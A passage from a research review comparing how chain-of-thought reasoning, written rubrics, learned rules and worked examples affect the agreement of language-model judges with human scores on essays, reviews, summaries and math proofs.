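| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Direct | 0.086 | 0.124 | 0.231 | 1.182 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | CoT | 0.055 | 0.174 | 0.256 | 0.312 | 0.493 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Chain-of-Rule | 0.298 | 0.323 | 0.320 | 0.209 | 0.586 |

On essays, CoT lowered QWK below direct scoring for all three models, and Chain-of-Rule gave the highest QWK for all three. Qwen-7B's QWK was 0.194 higher with the rules than with CoT but only 0.030 higher than with direct scoring, so most of the gap between the rules and CoT comes from the drop under CoT. The corresponding figures for Qwen-32B are 0.092 and 0.032. Only DeepSeek improved greatly over direct scoring, by 0.212. This may be because DeepSeek also tested every rule during the search, so the surviving rules suit the way it interprets them.

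On every task except the essays, CoT usually did better than direct scoring. Using two measures for each task, Meng and Mao found that it won 15 of 18 comparisons on the other three tasks, though several only narrowly. Their data therefore do not support a general claim that reasoning makes judges worse. On the reviews, CoT cut DeepSeek's MAE from 1.182 to 0.312 stars, and the rules cut it further, to 0.209. The rules did not consistently help the two Qwen models there. Qwen-7B's error was 1.21 with direct scoring, 1.18 with CoT and 1.20 with rules. Meng and Mao suggest that short reviews don't call for much analysis. That would make sense if the small models were already good at rating them, but an average error of more than a star is poor.

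Training raised Qwen-7B's essay QWK from 0.316 with Chain-of-Rule to 0.379, the best in the study, but raised tau only from 0.325 to 0.326. The judge had learned where on the scale to put the essays, but it ordered them no better than before. On reviews, its MAE fell from 1.20 to 0.366. Removing the order reward made results noticeably worse on essays but hardly changed them on reviews.

### Better order, worse agreement

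With CoT, DeepSeek's tau on the essays rose from 0.124 to 0.174, so it ordered them somewhat better than with direct scoring, but its QWK fell from 0.086 to 0.055.

Rewriting the formula for QWK shows how both can happen. Let σₕ and σⱼ be the standard deviations of the human and judge scores, r the Pearson correlation between them and d the offset. The average squared distance between the two scores of a text is then σₕ² + σⱼ² + d² − 2rσₕσⱼ. Shuffling the judge's scores destroys the correlation, so the average distance expected by chance lacks the last term. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting the result from 1 leaves

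QWK = 2rσₕσⱼ / (σₕ² + σⱼ² + d²)

A higher correlation raises QWK, but an offset in either direction lowers it, and so does a spread much narrower or wider than the human one. If human scores have a standard deviation of 1, a judge with the same spread, no offset and a correlation of 0.5 has a QWK of 0.5. If a new prompt raises the correlation to 0.6 but also halves the judge's spread and makes it one level too harsh, QWK drops to 0.27, although the judge has become better at telling good essays from bad.

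Something like this probably happened to DeepSeek. Its tau rose by about 40 percent while its QWK fell by about 36 percent. If r rose in step with tau, the rest of the formula must have shrunk to less than half its earlier value. Reasoning slightly improved DeepSeek's ordering of the essays but worsened their placement on the scale by more. Meng and Mao don't report the offset or spread of the CoT scores, so we can't tell which of the two caused the drop. Their plots of the score distributions cover only direct scoring, Chain-of-Rule and the trained judge. Direct scoring mostly gave 2s and 3s, though the most common human score was 4. Chain-of-Rule gave mostly 3s and 4s, and the trained judge came closest to the human distribution. With 1,200 essays, a tau near zero has a standard error of about 0.02, so DeepSeek's rise of 0.05 is suggestive at best.

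For the two Qwen models, CoT lowered tau as well, so it made the ordering itself worse. This fits Meng and Mao's explanation better, because a judge that changes its criteria from essay to essay should produce scores that are hard to compare, and this would show up in the order.

Current models have the same trouble placing scores on the scale. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, used 18 open-weight models to score 1,000 student essays from ASAP 2.0, a newer collection, and four commercial models to score a smaller sample. The best open-weight model reached a QWK of 0.604. Of the scores these models gave, 97 percent were 2, 3 or 4 on the six-point scale, compared with 85 percent of the human scores. The models gave an average score of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6.

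If placement is the problem, one could skip the rules and use the human scores to correct the judge's numbers afterwards. Rangel and Davalos tried this, using 100 human-scored essays to set the boundaries between levels. When they used one model as the judge, the best model's result on new essays fell from 0.604 to 0.538 after correction, because whole-number scores leave few places to put a boundary. Averaging the three best models before correction gave 0.621, and adding essay length raised this to 0.758. Length alone gave 0.688, higher than any open-weight model without human scores. So a hundred human scores can improve a judge's ratings considerably, but some of the improvement comes from features such as length that are not rubric criteria.

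### How far to trust the comparison

Several of Meng and Mao's baseline figures are hard to believe. With direct scoring, DeepSeek's correlation on SummEval was 0.009, which is what random numbers would give, while Qwen-7B, with about a thirtieth of the parameters, reached 0.401. DeepSeek's apparent gain of 0.484 from CoT on this task is more likely the result of direct scoring failing for some technical reason, perhaps because the program misread the answers or DeepSeek gave nearly every summary the same score.

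The review ratings look wrong in a similar way. Reported errors on this task, including those of two reasoning models and the purpose-trained baselines, are either between 0.2 and 0.4 stars or above 1.1. A judge that answered 3 every time would have an MAE of exactly 1.2 if all five ratings were equally common, and seven of the nine figures in the table lie between 1.1 and 1.22. Predicting stars from a review is not difficult, since RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, had an error of 0.226 after training. The errors of most of the prompted judges therefore probably don't measure how well they can rate reviews. If so, DeepSeek's large improvement with CoT shows that CoT got it to answer properly, but shows very little about its judgement.

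On essays, the trained baselines' results look suspicious. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, had a QWK of 0.017 after training on human-scored essays from the same two writing assignments as the test set. Purpose-trained models normally do well on ASAP. *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring* (Lee, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that one averaged about 0.79 across all eight assignments, with roughly a thousand training essays for each. *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor* (2024) gives QWKs of 0.721 and 0.814 for the two assignments that Meng and Mao used, apparently for the agreement between human graders. A figure near zero after training suggests a fault in the training or in the labels. One possible cause is the scoring scale. Official scores run from 2 to 12 for the first assignment and from 1 to 6 for the second,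 but Meng and Mao describe all of them as running from 1 to 6 without explaining the conversion.

Low agreement with human scores is less surprising in untrained judges. Lee and colleagues asked four models from 2023 to give a rationale and then a score, and QWK ranged from 0.032 to 0.206 on the first assignment and from 0.189 to 0.512 on the second. Under the usual bands, set out in *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a QWK below 0.2 is poor and one between 0.2 and 0.4 is fair. Every essay result in Meng and Mao's study is therefore poor or fair, including the trained judge's.

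Their main results also lack error bars, repeated runs and significance tests. That matters for the smaller differences, such as the rules' 0.03 advantage over direct scoring for the two Qwen models, especially because Chain-of-Rule picks one of five rules at random. With 1,200 essays, the drop from 0.286 to 0.122 with CoT is too large to be sampling noise, but a differently worded CoT prompt might not have caused it.

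### Separating the rules from the reasoning

Even with sound baselines, the study would not compare reasoning against rules, because both prompts involve scoring criteria and written analysis. The "CoT" prompt asks the judge to invent criteria and then apply them, which is more than an instruction to think step by step. Chain-of-Rule differs by supplying score descriptions, which are the same or nearly the same for every text and were selected using 200 human scores that did not inform the CoT judge. Meng and Mao gave both prompts the same aspect names, so the CoT judge mainly had to invent descriptions of what a 2 or a 5 looks like.

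Harada, Yoshida and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the rules. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), every prompt asks for a score with a rationale, so only the criteria vary. The model scores ten essays, compares its scores with the human graders', and rewrites its rubric. The new rubric replaces the old one only if it raises QWK on a separate set of 100 scored essays. Ten rounds use 200 human scores in total, as many as Meng and Mao's search.

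On the first ASAP assignment, a one-line prompt that gave only the scale had a QWK of 0.17, and the rubric refined from it reached 0.48. Refining the official human rubric raised its QWK from 0.26 to 0.46. These gains are about the same size as DeepSeek's gain from CoT to Chain-of-Rule, and Harada and colleagues repeated both the searches and the tests, although the test set had only 179 essays. So learned rules can help a judge a great deal when the amount of reasoning stays the same, but they don't always. On TOEFL11, a collection of essays by learners of English scored on just three levels, refinement raised the one-line prompt's QWK from 0.57 to 0.64 but lowered the human rubric's from 0.58 to 0.56. Of the five models tested, refinement helped four on ASAP and two on TOEFL11.

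The refined rubrics contain many rules of the form "if X is observed, assign score s". Such rules can shift a judge's scores up or down without making it any better at comparing essays. Harada and colleagues report only QWK, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from such shifts.

Fixed rules that a model invents in advance might work as well as rules learned from human scores. *HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) tested this on summaries and stories. Its system learns detailed criteria from 30 human-scored texts and from published research on evaluation. The judge then scores a text on five of these criteria separately, with CoT each time, and the program averages the five scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Spearman's rho for the coherence of SummEval summaries was 0.50 with ordinary CoT, 0.58 with the learned criteria, and 0.55 with five criteria that the model wrote from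 its own general knowledge. Most of the gain therefore did not require human scores.

Averaged over all tasks and both judges, invented criteria lowered the correlations by 7.25 percent. The human scores contributed roughly that much at most, because the invented criteria also lacked the published research. Putting all five learned criteria into one prompt and asking for one score lowered the correlations slightly more, by 8.19 percent. Scoring each aspect separately therefore mattered about as much as learning the aspects from people, perhaps partly because an average of five scores has fewer ties. Invented criteria sometimes did better than learned ones, as when GPT-4o-mini rated the relevance of stories to their prompts (0.58 against 0.49).

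Criteria learned on one set of summaries or stories also worked about as well on another, with an average change of less than 1 percent. They seem to capture what makes a text coherent or relevant in general, more than the habits of one group of raters. But these results are all correlations, which ignore the offset. Learning how harshly a particular group of teachers marks may well require their scores.

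Lee and colleagues greatly improved essay scoring without learning from human scores. They had ChatGPT write criteria once from the official guidelines, had the judge quote and assess relevant passages for each aspect before scoring it, and stretched the resulting averages over the full scale. Llama-2-13B's QWK rose from 0.158 to 0.591 on the first ASAP assignment and from 0.189 to 0.541 on the second. Both final values are well above any in Meng and Mao's study, whose figures pool the two assignments. Removing the score descriptions lowered the average QWK considerably, so the fixed descriptions matter here too. The stretching must account for some of the remaining improvement, because it undoes the crowding that lowers QWK.

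However, criteria that a model invents are not reliably good. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that in pairwise judging, judges sometimes did worse with criteria that a model had written without seeing any responses than with no criteria. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, found that a model applies its own criteria consistently but that different models' criteria have less in common. Both results suggest that letting a judge make up its standards as it goes, as Meng and Mao's CoT prompt does, is risky.

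A prompt can also include scored texts as examples. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports no major improvement from adding CoT instructions to a prompt that already contained graded examples, in tests on Austrian school-leaving essays. No study covered here gives a judge learned rules and asks for only a score, without reasoning, so the comparison remains incomplete. Experiments that vary both written criteria and reasoning have used criteria written by people.

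### Reasoning that leads to the human score

Human raters usually record a score but not their reasoning. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) try to reconstruct that reasoning and use it to write better guidelines. They give a reasoning model the original rating instructions and a text, and have it reason to a score sixteen times. They keep the first attempt that matches the human score, if any does.

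Matching the human score is a coarse filter for reasoning. On a five-point scale, a model that picked levels at random would match the human score at least once in sixteen tries for 97 percent of texts. Real models are not random, and they may miss extreme scores even after sixteen attempts, but a match is still weak evidence that the model's reasoning resembles the human rater's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not guarantee this, but they claim that such reasoning is useful.

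To write new guidelines, the researchers first take ten pieces of reasoning for each score level and have a language model condense them into a step-by-step procedure. Then they take fifty per level, extract short criticisms such as a missing plot, group similar ones together and pick the most typical of each group. The model uses these criticisms to write new score descriptions. The original guidelines for rating a story's complexity defined a 3 as some complexity without depth in certain areas. The new ones define it as a story that introduces several elements but fails to develop them or fit them together.

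In one of the researchers' examples, people had rated a story's complexity 2. Under the original guidelines, Claude gave it a 1 because it lacked structure, and DeepSeek gave it a 3 because its surreal touches added complexity. Under the new guidelines, both listed the story's elements, found them undeveloped and gave it a 2. Both models reasoned in writing under both sets of guidelines, but with the new ones they weighed the same things.

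Four judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1) rated texts on eight qualities, using both the old and the new guidelines. The table gives their average results with guidelines based on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared distance from the human score, so lower is better.

| Quality | Tau, original | Tau, refined | MSE, original | MSE, refined |
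|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, complexity | 0.428 | 0.512 | 1.116 | 0.634 |
| Stories, engagement | 0.303 | 0.380 | 2.044 | 1.525 |
| Student essays | 0.421 | 0.491 | 0.945 | 0.895 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.166 | 0.188 | 2.861 | 2.591 |
| Summaries, fluency | 0.142 | 0.192 | 3.121 | 2.203 |
| Translations | 0.347 | 0.368 | 2.392 | 1.942 |
| Chatbot replies, correctness | 0.354 | 0.370 | 1.920 | 1.724 |
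| Chatbot replies, helpfulness | 0.366 | 0.390 | 1.801 | 1.642 |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.361 | 2.025 | 1.645 |

Order and distance both improved on all eight, unlike in DeepSeek's essay scores with CoT. Most of the changes were modest, and with only four judges to test, the improvement in tau was statistically significant for three of the eight and the improvement in MSE for four. Guidelines based on the reasoning of another model, gpt-oss-120b, helped less. They raised the average tau to 0.341 but lowered tau for story complexity. The judges also agreed more with each other, as their average ICC rose from 0.580 to 0.621. For engagement, however, it fell from 0.883 to 0.810, perhaps because the original guidelines had led them all to the same mistakes.

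Zhang and colleagues tested the new procedure and the new score descriptions separately on three of the qualities. Each raised tau on its own. For engagement, they did about equally well (0.372 with the procedure, 0.380 with the descriptions). The procedure helped more for the correctness of chatbot replies, and the descriptions helped more for the consistency of summaries, where the original instructions had lacked a detailed scale. So it can help to tell a judge how to reason, which "think step by step" alone doesn't do.

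The researchers did not include a useful control, such as guidelines built from unfiltered reasoning or from reasoning that had ended in the wrong score, so part of the improvement could come from longer and more explicit instructions rather than from the human scores. The texts were also the easier ones, because the researchers left out any text scored by several raters if the standard deviation of its scores exceeded 1. This removed nearly two-thirds of the translations.

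Zhang and colleagues also used the reconstructed reasoning to train a small judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Its average tau rose from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the human scores alone left it at 0.191. They conclude that the reasoning is essential. The comparison puts score-only training at a slight disadvantage, since it trains a model built to reason to answer without reasoning. Two results also got worse despite the higher average. For the engagement of stories, tau fell from 0.275 to 0.048. For the consistency of summaries, tau rose from 0.141 to 0.276 but MSE worsened from 2.904 to 3.476, so the judge ordered the summaries better while its scores moved further from the human ones.

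## Reasoning with and without written criteria

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) varied written criteria and reasoning independently, which the experiments with learned rules had not done. GPT-4o scored the same answers with and without criteria, and in each case with and without reasoning.

### Varying criteria and reasoning separately

GPT-4o scored answers by three older models (Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen1.5-7B and GPT-3.5) to items from BiGGen Bench, a benchmark of open-ended tasks such as following instructions and using tools. Each item has a reference answer that deserves a 5 and its own handwritten criteria, which name a quality and describe an answer at each level from 1 to 5.

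The full prompt contains the task, the answer to be rated, a reference answer, the criteria and an instruction to write detailed feedback before the score. For direct scoring, Yamauchi and colleagues ended the prompt with the label that normally comes just before the score, so that GPT-4o would skip the feedback and give a number. In other versions they removed the criteria, the reference answer or both. The prompt without criteria, adapted from MT-Bench, still lists general qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, but it doesn't describe what would earn a 2 or a 4 on the specific task.

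GPT-4o scored each answer five times, and the researchers averaged the five scores. These averages had the following correlations with the human scores:

| What the prompt includes | Direct | CoT | Change with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.664 | 0.666 | +0.002 |
| Reference answer only | 0.570 | 0.591 | +0.021 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | +0.065 |

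With direct scoring, adding criteria raised the correlation by 0.094 if the judge had a reference answer and by 0.219 if it did not. With CoT, the gains were 0.075 and 0.151. On average, adding criteria raised the correlation by 0.135, while CoT raised it by 0.021.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning helped only when the judge had no written criteria, and it recovered only part of the agreement with human ratings that was lost by removing them. Without a reference answer, removing the criteria lowered direct scoring's agreement by 0.219, and CoT recovered 0.065 of that, or 30 percent. With a reference answer, CoT recovered 22 percent of the loss. A judge that scores directly with criteria therefore agrees with people better than one that reasons without them.

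In Meng and Mao's essay results, by contrast, CoT without score descriptions did worse than direct scoring. Perhaps a model can infer from a BiGGen Bench task what makes a good answer, but cannot infer the standards of a particular group of essay graders. The measure may also matter, since Meng and Mao's largest losses were in QWK, not rank correlation.

The reference answer overlaps with the criteria. It added 0.104 to 0.148 when the judge had no criteria, but only 0.023 to 0.028 when the judge had them.

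Yamauchi and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but only with CoT, so the comparison between CoT and direct scoring rests on one judge, GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They report no significance tests, so a difference of 0.02 could be noise. The effect of criteria is much larger and appears in both models. Removing them lowered Llama's performance by 0.086 with a reference answer and by 0.235 without one, more than it lowered GPT-4o's.

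### One score or the average of five

Without written criteria, CoT improved GPT-4o's ratings more when the model scored each answer once than when five scores were averaged. Yamauchi and colleagues produced the single scores by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word. With criteria, CoT still made almost no difference (the correlation was 0.636 without CoT and 0.635 with it when the judge also had the reference answer). Without criteria, CoT raised the correlation from 0.507 to 0.571 with a reference answer and from 0.378 to 0.466 without one. These gains of 0.064 and 0.088 were larger than the gains of 0.021 and 0.065 for averaged scores.

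Averaging several direct scores can partly substitute for reasoning. With a reference answer but no criteria, the average of five direct scores reached 0.570, practically the same as one score with CoT. A direct score is only a few tokens long, so generating five can take less compute than generating one page of feedback, especially if the model processes the prompt only once. Averaging was a poorer substitute when the model had neither a reference answer nor criteria, raising direct scoring only to 0.422.

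The mean of the five scores also did better than their median or the most common score. With the full prompt and direct scoring, the mean reached 0.664, the median 0.651 and the most common score 0.643, compared with 0.636 for a single greedy score. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute the mean's advantage to the fractions it preserves, as G-Eval's weighted average also does. With the full prompt, most of the mean's gain over the greedy score seems to come from these fractions, because taking the most common score added only 0.007. Without criteria, taking the most common score added 0.038 and the fractions another 0.025, so repeated scoring mattered more than the fractions there.

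Based on these results, Yamauchi and colleagues recommend direct scoring with averaging when the prompt has well-defined score descriptions. This is sound advice if the aim is a high correlation at low cost. The study doesn't show which method puts the scores at the right level, because it reports no offset, MAE or QWK.

### Consistency is not agreement with people

The researchers also measured how well GPT-4o's five scores for the same answer agreed with each other, using a version of Krippendorff's alpha that squares the distances between scores. With criteria, alpha was between 0.908 and 0.921 whether or not the judge reasoned. Without criteria, direct scoring was less consistent, with an alpha of 0.818 with a reference answer and 0.833 without one. CoT raised these figures to 0.909 and 0.896.

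A judge can score consistently and still disagree with human raters. With neither criteria nor a reference answer, the judge that reasoned had an alpha of 0.896, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.487 with the human ones. It gave much the same score each time, often on grounds that the human raters evidently didn't share. Rerunning the judge would not, by itself, reveal this disagreement.

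EvalBiasBench contains correct answers and answers designed to exploit judges' biases. GPT-4o itself wrote the criteria for this set, which were meant to lower the scores of the biased answers. With direct scoring, removing these criteria barely changed consistency (0.855 with them and 0.856 without), but removing the reference answer reduced it to 0.647. CoT brought it back up to 0.869. Yamauchi and colleagues conclude that clear criteria are crucial for consistency on this benchmark, but these figures suggest that the reference answer mattered far more for direct scoring. This is probably because many of the biased answers are wrong, and a judge without the reference answer has to work out the right one.

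### Describing only the ends of the scale

Writing five score descriptions for every item is a lot of work, so Yamauchi and colleagues tested which ones are necessary. The judge's scores correlated best with human scores when the prompt described only levels 1 and 5, though only slightly better than when it described all five. For the school essay, the prompt would describe only an essay whose every paragraph follows from the one before and an essay with no visible order, and the judge would place all other essays in between.

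Describing the middle levels of the scale may still be worthwhile when the level itself matters, because marking every middling essay one level too low would barely lower a judge's correlation. Describing only the two ends may be enough for ranking chatbots, but a teacher whose pass mark is 3 has more reason to describe the middle.

### Free and structured reasoning in mathematics

The instruction "Write detailed feedback" does not specify how the judge should reason. *Rethinking LLM Judges* (2026) separates this free-form reasoning from reasoning that follows a set structure. The study used two sets of human-graded solutions to competition problems, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. The first is named after *Putnam-AXIOM*, a benchmark of 522 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, and the second after the International Mathematical Olympiad.

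Unconstrained CoT often made the judges less consistent and did not significantly change their performance. Structured CoT restored their consistency and often brought their scores closer to the human grades than a single direct score did. The pattern was strongest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. These results qualify JUDGE-BENCH's finding that CoT brings no reliable improvement, since the prompt there was just "Let's think step by step".

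The loss of consistency also contrasts with the results on BiGGen Bench, where free reasoning either made GPT-4o's scores more consistent or left their consistency unchanged. The difference may arise because a long proof has many places to find fault, so a judge that reasons freely could focus on one step in the first run and another in the second.

Comparative prompting was the most dependable method in *Rethinking LLM Judges*. In this method, the judge explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer and grades it in a single pass. It ranked among the top three methods for correlation with human grades on all five models, and first on three of them. G-Eval and other multi-step procedures, such as a debate between models, consistently did worse than simpler methods.

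In *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs, adding a reference solution to the marking scheme made the automatic grader slightly worse. This seems to contradict the advice to use a reference. The test compared the grader's marks with those of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which may differ from human marks. But in BiGGen Bench, the reference answer also added little once the judge had detailed criteria, which suggests another explanation. A marking scheme already lists what a good solution must contain, so a reference may give the judge little except more text to read.

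Adding structure doesn't always help. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested judges on mathematics written by real students and added an explicit verification phase before the score. This often raised the failure rate, and the judge matched the human mark exactly on only 35.3 percent of answers. Even when the judge was shown two graded answers to the same problem, exact agreement stayed below 40 percent for both Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro. In tests of automated grading by the research organisation RAND, giving the judge a single rubric reduced the normalised error by 9 to 25 percentage points, more than any of the complicated pipelines did. Splitting the criteria into separate parts consistently did worse than simpler approaches. Scoring five criteria separately did help in HypoEval, so the value of splitting seems to depend on the task.

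One elaborate method did work well. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had a model argue for every possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rated how fair these arguments were, and over sixteen rounds a search procedure focused mostly on the marks that looked most promising. This raised QWK by 26.4 percent over an earlier proof grader and reduced grading error by 14 percent. A model reasoning freely tends to settle on one mark and support it, whereas here it has to argue for a 2 as well as a 5. The method requires many calls to the model for each proof.

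The best method may also vary from one problem to the next. *Mixture of Graders* compares 13 grading strategies on Putnam-AXIOM-Grading, which has 500 problems and 1,000 solutions, and on IMO-GradingBench. Comparative prompting was the best single choice on average, but in hindsight another strategy was better for 76 percent of problems. That figure is weak evidence, because if all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, another strategy would beat any fixed choice on 12 out of 13 problems, or 92 percent. A small model trained to pick a strategy from the problem and the reference answer alone provides better evidence. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 27.8 percent compared with the best fixed strategy, which it could not have done if the differences between problems were only luck.

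### Reasoning that has to quote the rubric

An older experiment with GPT-3.5 gives a detailed example of structured reasoning. Chen and Wan (2024), in *Achieving Human Level Partial Credit Grading of Written Responses*, used the model to grade students' explanations from a university physics exam. The question described two swimmers on frictionless water slides of the same height, one straight and one curved, and asked which would be faster at the bottom. Students who chose the wrong answer could still earn partial credit for their reasoning, and the study used the 40 explanations these students wrote.

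The rubric had three items, each worth one point. The student had to name the conservation of energy or the work-energy theorem, explain why it applied, and state that potential energy becomes kinetic energy. Chen and Wan tested three prompts, all of which asked for reasoning:

- The "naïve" prompt gave the rubric and asked for step-by-step reasoning on each item, followed by a 1 or a 0.
- The "detailed-rubric" prompt added notes on what counts, for instance that the explanation must contain "frictionless", "smooth" or a similar phrase.
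- The "scaffolded" prompt had the same detailed rubric but made GPT-3.5 fill in a fixed form. For each item it had to quote the rubric, quote the most relevant part of the student's answer (or state that there was none), say whether the two were similar, and only then give the mark.

The table compares the results with the marks of two human raters. An answer counts as a full match only if all three marks agree.

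| Compared with | Full match, rater 1 | Full match, rater 2 | QWK, rater 1 | QWK, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve prompt | 55% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Detailed-rubric prompt | 60% | 60% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Scaffolded prompt | 83% | 70% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| The other human rater | 75% | 75% | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The additional notes alone slightly increased the number of full matches but slightly lowered QWK. Agreement rose to about the level of a second human rater only when GPT-3.5 had to quote the notes and compare them with the student's words. This suggests that a judge can have good criteria in its prompt and still make little use of them.

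Chen and Wan offer two explanations for the gain. The form ties each mark to a comparison with the rubric, which keeps the model from inventing plausible-sounding reasons. It also makes the model reason before it marks, which GPT-3.5 did not consistently do under the naïve prompt. If the second explanation accounts for most of the gain, the experiment shows more about the effect of getting a weak model to reason at all than about the effect of structure. The experiment had no direct-scoring prompt for comparison, so it can't show how much any of the three kinds of reasoning helped.

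The improvement is also less certain than the percentages make it look. With 40 answers, the rise from 60 to 83 percent amounts to about nine answers, and the corresponding rise for rater 2 is four. Rater 1 had written the notes in the rubric, which may be why the judge agreed with that rater more. More than half of the students had earned no points. Chen and Wan warn that the scaffolded prompt's performance was unstable in preliminary tests on a larger set of answers. In the same tests, the newer GPT-4o reliably reached about 75 percent agreement using the detailed rubric without the scaffold. The scaffold may therefore have made up for a weakness that later models mostly no longer have.

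A judge that follows its rubric closely will also follow the rubric's mistakes. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena platform for testing models on mathematics, reports that small wording faults in the marking schemes often misled its jury of three of the strongest models of the time, and were a major source of disagreement with human graders. In 2023, Chiang and Lee similarly found that a faulty definition of fluency harmed a judge's ratings more when the judge analysed the text before rating it.

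*Applying large language models and chain-of-thought for automatic scoring* (Lee, Latif and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study whose design cannot establish that reasoning needs a rubric to be useful, although its results seem to show this. GPT-4 sorted 1,650 science answers by middle-school students into two or three levels. Average exact agreement was 0.549 with a plain prompt, 0.553 with "Let's think step by step" added, and 0.683 with both that instruction and the rubric.

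Only the last prompt included the exam question, so under the other two GPT-4 was grading answers to a question it hadn't seen. The score of 0.55 is not far above the 0.42 that blind guessing would give on this mixture of tasks. GPT-4 also explained its scores under the plain prompt without being asked, so the first two prompts differed less than their names suggest. The study did not test the rubric without CoT. In Yamauchi and colleagues' data, results from that combination show that criteria work well without reasoning.

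### From checkable answers to subjective ratings

Under Chen and Wan's rubric, the judge checks whether the student wrote each listed item, such as "frictionless" or something similar, and the score is the number of items found. Written reasoning is useful here because the judge can quote the words that decide the mark. There is no such list for rating how engaging a story is, and two raters can agree on everything the story contains and still give it a 3 and a 4. Reference answers are also harder to use for stories, because two excellent stories may have nothing in common and a judge would be wrong to mark one down for every difference from the other.

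Marking a mathematical proof still takes judgment, even with a marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to six olympiad problems and planted errors in them, each chosen to cost a certain number of points under the scheme. Two expert graders gave the same mark out of 7 to only 58 percent of the 48 resulting solutions, with a QWK of 0.76, and were within one point of each other on 85 percent. The experts may well have seen the same errors but deducted different amounts for them.

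Models have the same difficulty. *RefGrader* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably flagged incorrect solutions when it graded in a single step, but struggled to decide how much partial credit they deserved. Whether a solution contains an error can be checked, but choosing between a 3 and a 5 requires a sense of the scale, as rating an essay does. Results from mathematics therefore apply to subjective ratings to some extent, but only those on assigning partial credit, where judges are weakest.

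School essays offer a more direct test, since they are exam work with a rubric but few steps that anyone could check. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B score 1,500 stories by pupils in grades 6 to 8 on a scale from 0 to 4. Every prompt contained the rubric. Half of the prompts also had detailed guidance on what the score is meant to measure, which features of a story count as evidence and how to turn that evidence into a score. The table shows the QWK between the model's scores and the human scores.

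| Grade | Rubric, plain prompt | Rubric, CoT | Rubric and guidance, plain prompt | Rubric and guidance, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.626 | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.654 |
| 7 | 0.635 | 0.524 | 0.727 | 0.622 |
| 8 | 0.639 | 0.547 | 0.706 | 0.671 |

CoT lowered QWK in all six comparisons, by an average of 0.110 without the guidance and 0.055 with it. It also lowered Spearman's rho every time, so the judge became worse at ranking the stories as well as at placing them on the scale. Without the guidance, the judge with CoT gave about 59 percent of the stories a 2, while people gave 20 percent of them a 2.

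Reasoning can therefore do harm even when the prompt includes a rubric. It made no difference to GPT-4o with BiGGen Bench's criteria, which people had written separately for each item. It did harm with the pupils' stories, which had a general rubric for narrative writing that leaves more to interpretation. In both studies the effect of reasoning was smaller when the prompt was more specific, although the effect was a benefit on BiGGen Bench and a loss on the stories.

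Two features of the essay study make it hard to say exactly what caused the loss. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model and can reason under any prompt, so the study compares its usual behaviour with the same behaviour plus an instruction to reason. In the version Xiong and colleagues describe, the guidance, as well as giving criteria, tells the judge to identify evidence in the story, match it to a score description, state its rationale and check whether something irrelevant, such as length or copied text, could explain what it found. These steps are close to Chen and Wan's scaffold, so the plain prompt with guidance may already have contained the useful kind of structure.

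Worked examples helped far more than an instruction to reason. QWK rose to between 0.814 and 0.886 when the prompt included both the guidance and five sample stories, one for each score, each followed by an analysis that linked it to the rubric. With examples but no guidance, QWK reached only 0.691 to 0.710. Some of this difference may come from better examples, because Xiong and colleagues credit the guidance partly with helping them choose the examples. The two human raters still agreed with each other more closely (QWK 0.94 to 0.96) than any version of the judge agreed with them.

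## Detailed scoring instructions for toxicity, sentiment and dialogue

A language model is trained on many reviews, complaints and online quarrels, so it may already have learned roughly what people mean by "toxic". If so, detailed scoring instructions will add little. They should matter more when the raters' standard is unusual, or when the model is too weak to have learned the ordinary one.

In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) gave six models three prompts of increasing detail. The first was a request for a score from 1 to 5 for general quality. The second named a specific quality, such as "logicality", without defining it. The third defined the quality and described every level. None of the prompts included a request for reasoning. Over eight datasets and 34 qualities, the average Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.304 with the first prompt,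 0.341 with the second and 0.358 with the third. Naming the quality therefore raised the correlation about twice as much as adding a definition and level descriptions did.

The strongest model, GPT-4 Turbo, gained almost nothing from the full descriptions (0.468 to 0.469), while two of the smallest, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained more than 0.05 each. The descriptions raised the average correlation from 0.273 to 0.340 on one collection of stories, but it stayed at 0.426 on the Topical-Chat dialogues.

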